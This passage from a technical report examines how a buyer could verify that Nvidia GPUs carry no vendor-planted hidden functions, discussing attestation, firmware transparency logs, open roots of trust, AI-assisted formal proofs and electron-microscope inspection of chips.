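A GPU can also fail attestation when nobody has tampered with it. On some GPUs of the H100's generation, Nvidia's diagnostic software permanently switches off faulty memory channels by changing fuses. This changes the measurements, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognise the new values, so repaired GPUs can fail attestation. Nvidia told customers that such failures were not a security vulnerability. The measurements can therefore detect a small change in the hardware's configuration, but customers could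 not tell a repair from tampering without relying on Nvidia's explanation.

### When the vendor is the suspect

Attestation works well against outsiders. Someone who intercepts a shipment and alters the firmware must get the altered version past the GPU's signature checks and then make the GPU report the original measurements. A counterfeiter would need a key that Nvidia had certified.

Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 5% chance that someone altered a chip's firmware in transit, and attestation would catch 95% of such changes. If the chip passes, the buyer should lower that estimate to about 0.3%.

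If the buyer suspects Nvidia of planting a hidden function, the same pass is almost no evidence against it. A GPU with such a function would pass attestation as reliably as a clean one, so the likelihood ratio is 1. A buyer who thought a hidden function was 20% likely before the check should not change that estimate.

The reasoning is circular because Nvidia controls every part of the check. It puts the secret key in the chip, writes the boot code that starts the measuring, certifies the keys and publishes the reference values. Nvidia could include a hidden function in an ordinary firmware release, or approve an extra reference value for a version it sends to only one customer. It could also design the chip to report the standard measurements whatever it is running, which would be harder to detect because every file outside the chip would look normal.

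NVIDIA says that the private signing key in each of its newer Blackwell GPUs is never exposed to software, firmware or the host system. A buyer cannot tell from this whether someone kept a copy of the key at the factory. Anyone with a copy could produce valid attestation reports on an ordinary computer with no GPU.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that covers confidential computing, warns that attestation protocols do not stop a manufacturer and a spy agency from jointly producing valid attestations. It says they could use these to add a fake device to a trusted network, but not necessarily to read data inside a genuine device that was already running. A fake device is a greater danger to a company that sends its data to rented machines than to one that knows exactly which machines it bought.

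Attestation reports can still be useful as records. If researchers later found a backdoor in one version of the firmware, a buyer that had kept its reports could work out which of its GPUs had run that version and when. The signed reference values would also make it hard for Nvidia to deny that it had approved the firmware.

### Checking through Nvidia or locally

A buyer can have Nvidia do the comparison by sending the GPU's evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which checks it in the cloud and returns a signed token that the buyer's other software can read. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses the same service. Nvidia runs the service in a protected environment that itself supports attestation. This could help show which software the service runs, but the reference values still come from Nvidia.

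The buyer can instead run the verifier on its own server. Nvidia publishes the source code of its attestation tools, so the buyer can check how they compare the values, or write its own tools. But in the setup that Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes, the verifier still gets the reference values and the list of revoked certificates from Nvidia's cloud.

Trust Outpost is a product for sites without an internet connection. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says the product stores copies of the reference and revocation data on the customer's premises. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to use it.

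| | Remote service | Local verifier | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | Nvidia | The buyer | The buyer |
| Source of the reference values | Nvidia | Nvidia's cloud | Stored copies of Nvidia's files |
| Source of revocation data | Nvidia | Nvidia's cloud | Stored copies of Nvidia's data |
| Who certifies the GPU's identity | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia |

Nvidia's *Integration Options* rates the remote service "Highest" for security and the other two "High". That may be right for a customer worried about mistakes in its own set-up, but a customer that suspects Nvidia should probably reverse the order. The guide recommends local checking for isolated networks and promises "zero network dependencies after setup", but its table rates the network dependency as medium. A buyer planning to work offline should test whether local checking works without a network before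 relying on it.

A buyer who uses another company's verifier may still depend on the chip's vendor. Intel's attestation service can cover a server with an Nvidia GPU, but in the arrangement Intel describes, Nvidia's remote service still verifies the GPU, using Nvidia's reference values.

Attestation also gives Nvidia information about the buyer. Nvidia collects IP addresses and the GPU's unique identity, according to the privacy notices for both the remote service and the reference-value service. An IP address often reveals which country a machine is in, so checking the chips could disclose their location to Nvidia even if the buyer wants to keep it private.

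Nvidia's control over revocation also gives it some power over buyers. If it revoked the certificates of one customer's GPUs, the chips would still work but would fail attestation, and any software that required a pass would stop using them. The buyer could change that requirement in its own software, but a company renting out the GPUs might have customers who insist on it.

### Checking reference values against reviewed code

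Nvidia generates the reference values when it builds the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware on the GPU's circuit board. The values therefore show what Nvidia built, and no outside reviewer has to approve them.

An independent reviewer that had established binary equivalence could publish its own reference values for the buyer to compare with its GPU's measurements. Part of this system already exists, since reports under the S.A.F.E. audit programme identify the firmware by its fingerprint. The buyer would also need to know which files each of the GPU's 64 measurements covers.

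This would link the reviewed code to the running code, which the Huawei centre in Banbury struggled to do, but it would still depend on the GPU measuring itself correctly.

### Public logs of firmware

A vendor could still sign special firmware for one customer and publish a separate reference value for it. Buyers could look for this by comparing the reference files they receive. Nvidia lists its files for GPUs, network cards and switches on a public service, according to a page from the IETF, an internet standards body. If two buyers downloaded different signed files for the same version, Nvidia would have to explain the difference. But an ordinary web service can show different lists to different visitors, and most buyers will never compare them.

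A transparency log is a public list that allows new entries but makes it obvious if anyone changes or deletes an old one. Each entry contains the fingerprint of one firmware release. The log's software calculates a fingerprint of each pair of entries, then does the same with the results until only one value, called the root, remains. The operator signs the root, which changes if any old entry is changed.

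With this structure, proving that a release is in the log also takes little data. For a log with a million entries, the operator supplies only about 20 fingerprints. The buyer combines them with the fingerprint of its own firmware and checks that the result matches the signed root.

A buyer could refuse to install any firmware that was not in the public log. If Nvidia made a special version for that buyer, it would have to list that version in the log, where other customers and researchers could ask what it was for. Google, which has demonstrated a firmware log, says this rules out a covert attack on a single target but does not show that the firmware is good.

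The operator could try to cheat by keeping two logs and showing the second only to the target. Independent organisations called witnesses guard against this. Each witness signs a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the earlier roots it has signed. A single witness can establish that nobody has removed entries, but according to transparency.dev, a project that promotes such logs, only a set of witnesses can detect that different people are seeing different versions. A Chinese buyer could require a signature from a witness in China, and an American customer could require one from a witness in the United States, so neither would have to trust the other's witness.

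Logs also help if someone forces a vendor to cooperate. A speaker at FOSDEM (2025), a conference for open-source developers, described an attacker who obtains a signing key through theft or coercion and sends a signed update to a few targets. The log cannot prevent this attack, but it gives people a chance to notice it.

A vendor could still send everyone the same firmware with a hidden function that activates only on certain chips, and the log would show one ordinary release. But every customer's copy would then contain the hidden code, so the vendor would lose much of the secrecy that makes targeted functions attractive.

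On the H100, a buyer could do part of this check without trusting the GPU. The driver loads the GPU System Processor's firmware from files on the host computer, so the buyer can calculate the files' fingerprints and look them up. The buyer cannot do this for the boot code in the silicon.

Nvidia's GPU firmware appears to have no independently witnessed log. The closest work concerns the controllers that manage servers. CHIPS Alliance (2026), an open-source hardware consortium, listed an October 2026 talk by Dhananjay Phadke of Microsoft and Felipe Zimmerle da Nobrega Costa of KonaSense. Their design builds on the S.A.F.E. reports and gives each software package in the controller's firmware its own entry in a public log.

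### Open-source roots of trust

None of these measures helps if the chip reports false measurements. One response is to publish the design of the component that does the measuring. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra, the best-known project of this kind for data-centre chips. It is a small security block that chipmakers can build into their own processors, including GPUs.

Caliptra's RTL and firmware are public. Under the CHIPS Alliance specification, *Caliptra*, chipmakers should use them unmodified. When the chip starts, Caliptra records measurements of its code and configuration, including whether anyone has enabled debugging features that expose private data. It signs these measurements with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip.

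Any buyer can read this design without an invitation or a confidentiality agreement, and so can a competitor such as Huawei. Vendors can accept this more easily than publishing a whole GPU's design, because the block contains little that would help a rival build a faster chip. NCC Group (2023) published an outside review of the early design.

Publishing the RTL does not show that a particular chip contains it. The specification does not cover the physical design, fitting the block into the factory's process, or testing after manufacture. It also leaves out factory security, which it calls critical because someone could steal the secret there.

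The reliability of attestation also depends on the chip around the Caliptra block. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* describes two arrangements. In the older style of server chip, the manufacturer's own boot code runs first and controls the order in which firmware loads. In the newer arrangement, Caliptra controls the start-up process. A buyer that suspects the vendor should strongly prefer the newer one, because the closed boot code in the older one could give Caliptra a false measurement, which Caliptra would then sign.

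The H100 relies on Nvidia's own security processors, whose firmware is closed, so Nvidia's part in the project does not mean that its GPUs already offer this protection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, name untrusted suppliers as one of the severe challenges for security features built into AI chips. They call for thoroughly vetted open-source designs for secure start-up, and for leading AI chips to adopt them.

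OpenTitan, which Google and its partners launched in 2019, is another open-source root of trust. According to Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that summarised a Google announcement, Chromebooks with OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton were on sale by March 2026. Google planned to use the chips in its data centres later that year.

A separate chip of this kind could in principle replace the Microchip security chip on some Nvidia boards, and the buyer could have a supplier it trusts make it. But the chip could check only the firmware on the board, not the circuits inside the GPU. The Caliptra specification also warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip.

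### Keys that the buyer controls

Caliptra supports requiring the owner's signature on firmware as well as the vendor's, as the Open Compute Project's S.O.L.I.D. requirements recommend. The vendor could not then install a different version on its own, even if a government ordered it to.

The protection depends on the code in the chip that checks the signatures. If that code is closed, the vendor could have included an exception for itself, so an owner's signature is most useful with an open root of trust.

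Buyers can also control the key that identifies a chip. Jeff Andersen of Google and Fabrizio Damato of AMD were due to present a method for this at the same October 2026 event, according to CHIPS Alliance. The chip creates a new key pair and sends the owner a request that ties the pair to the chip's existing identity and current measurements. If satisfied, the owner issues its own certificate for the new key.

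After that, the owner could recognise its chips without contacting the vendor's certificate servers. The vendor would no longer learn when and where each check took place, and it could not invalidate the owner's certificate by revoking its own. Each vendor currently defines its own messages for this method. The Open Compute Project wants to include the method in the next version of SPDM, the standard protocol that hardware components use to authenticate each other.

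The owner still has to rely on the vendor's certificate to confirm that a chip is genuine when first enrolling it. The new private key is also stored inside the vendor's hardware, where the owner cannot check who else can use it.

### Physical access and forged attestations

The H100's confidential mode depends on an Intel or AMD processor, which protects the virtual machine that uses the GPU. In October 2025 researchers showed they could extract attestation keys from these processors, including fully updated ones, with physical access to the server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment cost less than $1,000. Using the stolen processor keys, and none from the GPUs, the researchers could run AI workloads on Nvidia GPUs without the promised protection and still pass attestation.

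In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues announced a further attack in *DDRop*. An attacker with brief physical access to a server could install a small device and later forge attestation reports for Intel's confidential virtual machines, so that a machine containing a backdoor would look exactly like the trusted one.

SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the 2025 problem. Both companies exclude this kind of physical attack from their products' security guarantees. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, argues that a real fix would require new memory-encryption hardware and is not realistic in the near term. *AMD SEV-SNP* treats the attacks as confirmation that the exclusion was right. That is reasonable as a description of the products' limits, but many customers use confidential computing because they do not trust the server operator, which has physical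 access to the machines.

The findings most weaken trust in attestation for people who use machines in someone else's building. A hospital that sends patient records to a rented GPU has less reason to believe the attestation it receives. A foreign buyer that keeps its GPUs in its own guarded data centre is at less risk, unless someone tampered with the servers before delivery. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention both tampering in transit and government-compelled access.

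Attestation is also less reliable when a vendor or government uses it to check on the buyer, because the buyer owns the server and can spend as long as it likes with the hardware. This affects some proposals for verifying where exported chips are.

Sakurai proposes a partial remedy that doesn't need new hardware. The organisation that owns a server signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. A customer first checks the normal attestation, then checks that its identifier matches the one in the certificate. This shows which organisation claims the machine, so the customer can judge whether that organisation is likely to guard it properly. In tests on Intel processors, the extra check took about five milliseconds.

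The certificate may also help with diversion attacks, in which a customer verifies a genuine server but the customer's data goes to a compromised one. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which examined seven ways of tying an attestation to the connection it is meant to protect and found that none prevented the attack.

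Sakurai's prototype covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors but not GPUs. Nvidia's GPUs also have unique identities, so a similar certificate for them seems feasible. But the proposal assumes that nobody tampered with the hardware before the organisation received it, and a buyer of imported chips may have no way to confirm that.

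## Mathematical proofs about a chip design

Attestation can identify the firmware on a chip but doesn't show what that firmware does. A mathematical proof can show that a design has a stated property for every possible input, including inputs nobody would think to test.

The Chinese regulator asked Nvidia for "relevant proof materials", which could mean any documents, test reports or signed statements that officials found persuasive, not necessarily a mathematical proof. In formal verification, a proof is a chain of logical steps that a computer program can check, so the buyer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it. But each proof covers only a precise statement about a specific design, and "the chip has no backdoors" is too vague to prove.

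### A secret key and an output pin

Imagine a small block of a chip that encrypts data. It holds a secret key, and one of its output pins should show only whether the block is busy. The buyer wants to know that no input can carry the key to this pin. Engineers can write the property as

pin(x, k) = pin(x, k′) for every input sequence x and all keys k and k′

In other words, changing only the key never changes the pin in any clock cycle.

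Suppose the designer has hidden a function in the block that makes the pin show the first bit of the key when a secret 64-bit value arrives. Random testing would almost never find that value. A verification tool that has the RTL can translate the circuit into a logical formula and use a program called a solver to look for an x, k and k′ that break the rule. Because the pin can reveal the key only if all 64 input bits match the secret value, the solver can work backwards from the pin to derive that value. If the solver shows that no such x, k and k′ exist, it has proved the property.

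A failed proof can help locate a trojan. *Design for Assurance* (2023) used failed proofs to trace a trojan in an encryption circuit back through two layers of registers to the condition that triggered it.

Triggers that depend on time are harder to find. Model checking treats the block as a machine that moves to a new state with each clock cycle, and checks whether it can ever reach a forbidden state. A block with only 100 one-bit storage cells has 2^100 states, or about 10^30, so many tools check only a limited number of cycles. At a billion cycles per second, a 500-hour timer fires after 1.8 × 10^15 cycles, far more than such a check can cover.

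A proof can cover unlimited time if the tool finds a suitable fact F about the block's state. Isenberg and Wehrheim (2014), in *Proof-Carrying Hardware via IC3*, give three conditions:

1. F is true when the block starts.
2. If F is true in one clock cycle, it is also true in the next.
3. Whenever F is true, the property holds.

For the busy pin, F might be the condition that the connection between the key and the pin is always off. If a timer eventually switches that connection on, the property is false and no suitable F exists, so a vendor could not produce a valid proof for that design, however long the delay.

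Equivalence checking compares two versions of a design, such as the RTL and the netlist that a synthesis tool made from it. The tool feeds the same inputs to both and combines their outputs in a comparison circuit:

z = (y₁ ⊕ y₁′) ∨ … ∨ (yₘ ⊕ yₘ′)

Here y₁ to yₘ are the outputs of one version, and y₁′ to yₘ′ are those of the other. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ, and ∨ means "or". If the solver proves that z can never be 1, the versions always behave alike. This check would expose a trojan that an infected synthesis tool had added, but not one already in the RTL, because both versions would contain it.

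Information-flow tracking attaches a label to the key and follows it through the design, as *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) explains. The label spreads when the circuit copies the key, and also when a bit of the key decides which of two other values the circuit passes on. If the label cannot reach the pin, the key cannot reach it either. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) uses the technique to look for timing leaks as well. The busy pin would leak information about the key if encryption took longer with some keys than with others.

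Labels can cause false alarms because they may spread to signals that reveal nothing useful. Encrypted output has to depend on the key, so engineers must declare it an exception. A hidden function could then leak the key through that output.

### Finding trojans without a clean reference

A buyer rarely has a clean design to compare with the vendor's. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that compares the design with itself. The tool gives two identical copies the same inputs from a certain moment on, but lets the solver assume any earlier history for each copy. For example, a trojan's counter may have almost reached its limit in one copy while the trojan is still dormant in the other. If the copies can ever behave differently, something in their earlier history affects the result.

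The method covers triggers of any length because the solver starts from the moment the trigger fires, without working through the sequence that led to it. It found every trojan of this type in the accelerators on Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with deliberately planted trojans. The main proof missed one timer that ran independently of the inputs, but a simple check for circuitry that the inputs never reach covers such cases.

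This method works only for accelerators whose results do not depend on earlier inputs. A GPU runs programs from memory, so two GPUs with different histories should behave differently. The method also misses triggers that depend only on the current input, because they would fire in both copies at once, but other techniques can find them.

### Designs delivered with a proof

Finding a proof can take far longer than checking it. *Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (Love, Jin and Makris, 2012) proposes that the vendor find the proof. The vendor and buyer first agree on the security properties and write them in formal logic. The vendor then delivers the design with a proof that it has those properties, and the buyer's computer checks the proof.

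Isenberg and Wehrheim use the fact F as the proof. For a 128-bit multiplier, their program took about 20.5 hours to find F, and a second program checked it in 0.17 seconds. For another of their circuits, though, checking the proof was less than three times as fast as finding it.

A dishonest vendor gains nothing by altering the proof, because the altered version either fails one of the three conditions or meets all three, in which case the property is still true. The buyer has to trust only its own checking software and its own translation of the design into logic.

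This scheme was meant for reconfigurable chips, whose owners can load new circuits after buying them. The buyer checks a design file and then loads that same file onto the chip. A GPU's circuits are permanent, so the buyer would have to trust the vendor's claim that the file they checked was the one used to make the chip. The vendor would also have to give the buyer the design.

### Proofs that keep the design secret

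*Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2023) defines a zero-knowledge proof as a way to prove knowledge of a secret that meets a certain condition without revealing the secret. The secret could be a chip design, and the condition that the design matches a public specification.

Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, built a system that lets a vendor prove that a circuit without memory matches its specification. The vendor first makes a cryptographic commitment to the circuit, which hides it from the buyer and prevents the vendor from changing it later. The vendor then assumes that the circuit and the specification differ for some input and derives a contradiction. Each step uses the rule that "x or a" and "not x or b" together imply "a or b". The buyer can verify every step without seeing the statements involved.

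The vendor must also prove that the sealed circuit contains no contradictions. Otherwise the vendor could commit to an impossible circuit, for example one with a wire that is always both 0 and 1, and use the contradiction to prove any claim, even a false one.

The system is very slow. For the S-box of the AES encryption standard, a circuit of roughly 200 logic gates, a proof took about 83 minutes, or 29 minutes with a method that reveals slightly more about the proof's structure. Verifying a multiplier took 53 seconds for 4-bit numbers, about 7 minutes for 5-bit numbers, and 69 minutes for 6-bit numbers. AI chips often use 16-bit floating-point numbers, which require an 11-bit multiplication. If the time kept growing tenfold with each extra bit, verifying an 11-bit multiplier would take about 13 years. The researchers suggest dividing circuits into smaller parts, which should help considerably.

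Even a fast version would not fully serve a GPU buyer. Shen and colleagues had in mind a company that buys a design to build into its own chip. After the sale, the vendor reveals the design, and the buyer checks that it matches the one in the proof. A GPU buyer receives a finished chip and never sees the design, so the vendor could prove something about a clean design and manufacture a different one.

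*BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) also hides the buyer's question from the vendor, which would appeal to a security agency that does not want to reveal what it is looking for. The system verified 12 of 13 designs, but only over a limited number of clock cycles. It also assumes that both sides follow the protocol. A vendor that cheated could supply a false design, so the method does not suit a buyer that suspects the vendor.

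An older proposal avoids most of the slow cryptography. In *Verification Across Intellectual Property Boundaries*, Chaki, Schallhart and Veith describe a server that the customer and supplier control jointly. The customer decides which checks the server runs on the supplier's source code, and the supplier controls the server's communications so that the code cannot leak. Ordinary verification tools could run on the server at close to normal speed, but both sides would have to trust it.

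### Proofs written by AI

Formal proofs about hardware used to take experts months or years. AI systems can now write many of them, while conventional software still checks the proofs and rejects any false steps. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes this division of work.

AI can also help with verification without producing a proof. Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) survey such uses in *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* and test some on NVDLA, Nvidia's published design of a small AI accelerator for embedded devices. Their AI agents examined the module that receives configuration commands, listed what needed protecting, described a possible attack and wrote tests for a simulator.

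The tests sent 31 requests. The module passed 30 of them to other parts of the accelerator without checking whether the sender had permission, and the agents flagged these as security violations. The other request went to an unused address that the test did not monitor. The module could hardly have checked permissions, because the 50-bit requests have no field to identify the sender or its privileges. The researchers stress that the rest of the chip may block untrusted senders before they reach the module. They simulated one module and did not attempt a proof or look for hidden functions.

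*QiMeng-TheoremV* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents to prove that NVDLA's unit for multiplying and adding 8-bit numbers gives the same results as Nvidia's official reference model for every input. The agents proposed a series of intermediate models, each slightly closer to the reference than the last. They discarded poor ones after quick tests with random inputs, then proved that each remaining model matched the ones before and after it. Lean, a widely used proof checker, verified the complete proof, which contains 15,521 theorems.

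The work took 6 hours and 48 minutes, while a commercial equivalence checker had not finished after 24 hours. Without the intermediate models, the agents needed about 10 hours for this unit and did not finish the study's two hardest designs within the time limit.

If this unit contained a trojan that could ever change its results, the proof would have failed. Most of the researchers work at Chinese universities and state institutes, and one is at the Chinese chipmaker Cambricon. They needed no special access, because the design was public. If Nvidia published more of its RTL, foreign buyers could write their own proofs.

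The agents also found a real bug in PicoRV32, a small open-source processor. The processor should ignore certain bits in the FENCE instruction, but those bits could make it set a stored value to zero. Nothing suggests that anyone planted the bug, but like a hidden function, it lets an unusual input have an effect the specification does not allow.

In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor*, Lee and Kang (2026) used AI agents to write most of the proof for a more complex processor design. The proof covers any program and any number of cores, but not caches, the small, fast memories that real processors rely on. The researchers designed the initial specifications themselves. An agent found a mistake in one of them, but an agent also modelled a memory operation incorrectly, and the researchers had to suggest a fix. The proof checker cannot catch every such mistake, because a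 proof can be valid but prove the wrong statement.

### From small circuits to a whole GPU

The published demonstrations are much smaller than a data-centre chip.

| Work | Circuit | What the proof shows | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isenberg and Wehrheim | 128-bit multiplier | Matches its specification | 20.5 hours to find, 0.17 seconds to check |
| Shen and colleagues | AES S-box | Matches a public specification, with the circuit kept secret | 83 minutes |
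| Cao and colleagues | NVDLA's 8-bit multiply-and-add unit | Matches Nvidia's reference model | 6 hours 48 minutes |
| Cao and colleagues | PicoRV32 processor | Follows the official rules for 38 instructions, except for the FENCE bug | 12 hours 59 minutes |
| Cao and colleagues | 32-bit floating-point multiply-and-add unit | Matches a standard reference program | 29 hours 39 minutes |

An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, tens of millions of times more than the S-box, which probably has one or two thousand. The task is somewhat easier than that ratio suggests, because a GPU contains thousands of copies of the same units, and one proof covers every identical copy. A buyer worried about remote shutdown could also start with the parts that control power and start-up.

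Separate proofs about the parts of a chip are not enough to prove that the whole chip is safe. Someone also has to prove that the connections between the parts are safe and that no other circuit can interfere with them, for example by cutting the power. No vendor appears to have published such a proof for a data-centre AI chip.

### SPARK at Nvidia

Nvidia already uses formal proof on some of its firmware. In late 2018 it began testing SPARK, a programming language whose tools can prove properties of a program. AdaCore sells SPARK tools, and its *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development* reports that a small Nvidia team converted most of two programs from C to SPARK in three months. One of these programs was a root of trust for code on several other security processors. By mid-2022 Nvidia had more than fifty developers trained in SPARK and was using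 it for parts of its boot code and for the checks that authenticate GPU firmware. AdaCore also helped Nvidia write a library for the SPDM protocol, which GPUs can use for attestation.

Most of these proofs show that a program has no run-time errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Reviewers at the Huawei centre in Banbury found that some of the code there risked this error. Ruling out such errors gives outside attackers fewer ways to break in. But a remote shutdown command can be free of run-time errors, so this kind of proof does little to address China's accusation.

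For some critical code, Nvidia's engineers prove that the program follows its specification. One of them, Cameron Buschardt, told AdaCore that the company could show customers "proof that this does exactly what the spec says it does". That would be valuable if customers could read the specification and rerun the proof, but Nvidia does not seem to have published either for its GPU firmware. Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* reports that the company has published the development process for its car software. Buyers can learn how Nvidia works from this, but they cannot use it to check a GPU.

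The proofs also cover only selected modules. Each Nvidia chipset contains 10 to 40 small control processors, according to Black Hat's *How to Secure Unique Ecosystem Shipping 1 Billion+ Cores?* (2025). In a talk quoted in Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale*, Nvidia's engineers explained that SPARK code can call code in C or other languages. The proof cannot guarantee what that other code does, so engineers have to test it.

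### Choosing what to prove

Somebody has to write down each forbidden behaviour before anyone can prove that it is absent. The buyer therefore has to guess what form a hidden function might take. The four accusations against the H20 could become statements like these:

| Accusation | A statement to prove | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location reporting | The chip answers no outside message without the owner's approval | Software on the host computer that answers instead |
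| Remote shutdown | No incoming message can stop the chip unless the owner has signed it | A built-in timer |
| Data leakage | Secret data affects only the outputs on an agreed list | Leaks through those outputs or through changes in power use |
| Secret slowdown | Each operation finishes within a stated number of clock cycles | A slower clock |

According to *Isadora* (2021), writing such properties takes significant manual work. The paper proposes a tool that drafts some of them automatically. An engineer still has to decide which ones matter.

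A complete specification would remove the need for a list, since any behaviour outside it would count as a violation. But the specification can be much longer than the design. Cao and colleagues compared the 1,240-line PicoRV32 design with a reference model of 56,482 lines. Nvidia publishes no complete specification of its GPUs. If it did, someone would have to check that the specification did not permit a hidden function.

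A proof also covers only a model of the hardware. The RTL describes ones and zeros, so it leaves out voltage, heat and radio signals. Cao and colleagues' method handles only designs with a single clock, while a GPU has many. Their software for translating the RTL into Lean could also introduce errors, because they tested it thoroughly but did not prove it correct. A proof about the RTL may also show little about the firmware.

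Security testers ran into this kind of limit when they attacked Nvidia firmware written in SPARK. Moy (2021), in *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link*, reports that they instead found a weakness in RISC-V, the instruction set on which the processor was based, and exploited it by physically disturbing the chip. Moy adds that SPARK's main proof tool does not check whether a program will run out of memory or finish on time.

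Formal proof is therefore most useful to a buyer that already has the design and can specify exactly what behavior it wants to rule out. A proof could then rule out some hidden functions that no realistic amount of testing would find. It would cover only the design, however, because the factory might have made a different circuit.

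## Inspecting the silicon itself

A buyer can find out which circuit the factory made by opening a chip and photographing it. The transistors are in the silicon at the bottom of the chip. Layers of metal wiring lie on top of them, and vertical connections called vias link the layers. These structures are too small for an ordinary microscope, so laboratories use a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across the surface and builds an image point by point.

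### From the package to a set of images

*CRESS* (2026), a study of hardware reverse engineering, outlines the usual procedure. Technicians remove the bare chip, or die, from its package mechanically or with chemicals. They cut through a sample to measure the thickness and materials of its layers, so that they can remove one layer without damaging the next. They then strip the die layer by layer, photographing each one with a scanning electron microscope (SEM). Software identifies the wires and vias in the images.

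With a complete set of images, analysts can reconstruct the chip's netlist. A buyer that has the layout can instead check the chip by photographing just its lowest layer. Designers build most digital logic from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each do a simple job, such as combining two bits. They fill the gaps between them with filler cells, which do no computing. The layout shows which cell should be at each position, so software can compare each photographed cell with the design. A person then checks any cell that doesn't appear to match.

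The time needed to image a chip depends heavily on magnification. The University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) gives figures for a chip 1.5 millimetres square. A single image of about four million pixels takes roughly eight minutes and can cover the whole chip, but it shows little detail. If each image covers a square only 20 micrometres wide, covering the chip takes 5,625 images and almost 31 days.

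### Who supplies the reference

The vendor owns the layout. The factory needs a copy to make the chip, but it normally has to keep its customers' designs confidential. A buyer would therefore need the vendor's consent to see the layout, and Nvidia has at least as much reason to protect its layouts as its RTL.

Even with the layout, the buyer learns only whether the factory followed it. If Nvidia had designed a shutdown circuit into a GPU, the layout would contain that circuit, and a chip with the circuit would match it. The layout is a useful golden reference only if the design is clean, which Puschner and colleagues explicitly assume in the best-known test of the method. They look for tampering during manufacture or transport. The method is therefore better suited to Nvidia checking its factory's work than to a Chinese buyer checking for functions that Nvidia designed in.

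A buyer without the layout can use a second chip as the reference. The University of Florida lecture describes thinning both chips from the back, photographing them with the same microscope settings and having software mark the differences. The buyer could take one chip from its own shipment and buy another anonymously abroad. This could expose a circuit added only to the buyer's chips, but not a function the vendor put in every chip. For the H20, a reference chip intended for a buyer outside China would also have been hard to find, unless a model sold elsewhere used the same silicon.

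A GPU also contains many copies of the same processing units, so an inspector could detect a change to one copy by comparing it with the others, without any outside reference. This would not work for the power and start-up circuits, where a shutdown function is more likely to be, because the chip has few copies of them.

### The Red Team vs. Blue Team study

The main public benchmark for this kind of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), by researchers in Germany and Belgium. They split into a red team, which hid changes, and a blue team, which searched for them without knowing what or where they were. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, named 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm) from oldest to newest.

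The chips already existed, so the red team altered the design files rather than the chips, as All About Circuits explains. It made ten changes for each chip at random positions. In four places, the chip had a logic cell where the altered layout showed only filler, and in six it had a different logic cell from the one in the layout. The 40 changes affected about 0.001% of the 3.4 million cells. The blue team then compared the untouched chips with the falsified layouts, which produces the same mismatches as comparing altered chips with true layouts.

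The blue team milled away most of the silicon from the back of each chip, dissolved the rest with choline hydroxide, and photographed the exposed cells with an SEM. Software stitched the images together and corrected small distortions to align them with the layout. It searched for added cells by looking for vias where the layout showed filler, which has none. It searched for replaced cells by comparing each cell with others that had the same label in the layout.

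| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area inspected (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computer time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

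The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Debris or dust affected 161 cells across the four chips and caused some of the false alarms. One person could review 360 suspicious cells in a day, but at the same false alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 245,000 false alarms.

These are good results for about six days of microscope time, but the samples are small. Finding six of six replaced cells is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. The red team also placed its changes at random. A real trojan that used added cells would probably need many of them (a 51-bit counter needs at least 51 storage cells), and the inspector would have to notice only one. A skilled attacker would instead replace a few cells with others that look very similar.

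### Cells that look alike

Other researchers have since used the images Puschner's team published to study that kind of attacker. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues asked whether the blue team had missed cells because the images were poor or because the cells looked alike. They combined up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise, then compared via positions in every pair of cells with the same width but different functions.

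Both explanations were partly right. The 28 nm images were noisier, and the cells in that generation also resembled each other more. On a scale where 1 means identical via patterns, the average pair scored 0.5 at 28 nm and between 0.35 and 0.37 in the older generations. Five pairs had identical patterns at 28 nm, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. The 65 nm chip had no identical pairs but several close ones. Most of the identical or similar pairs were logical opposites, meaning one cell outputs a 1 where the other outputs a 0.

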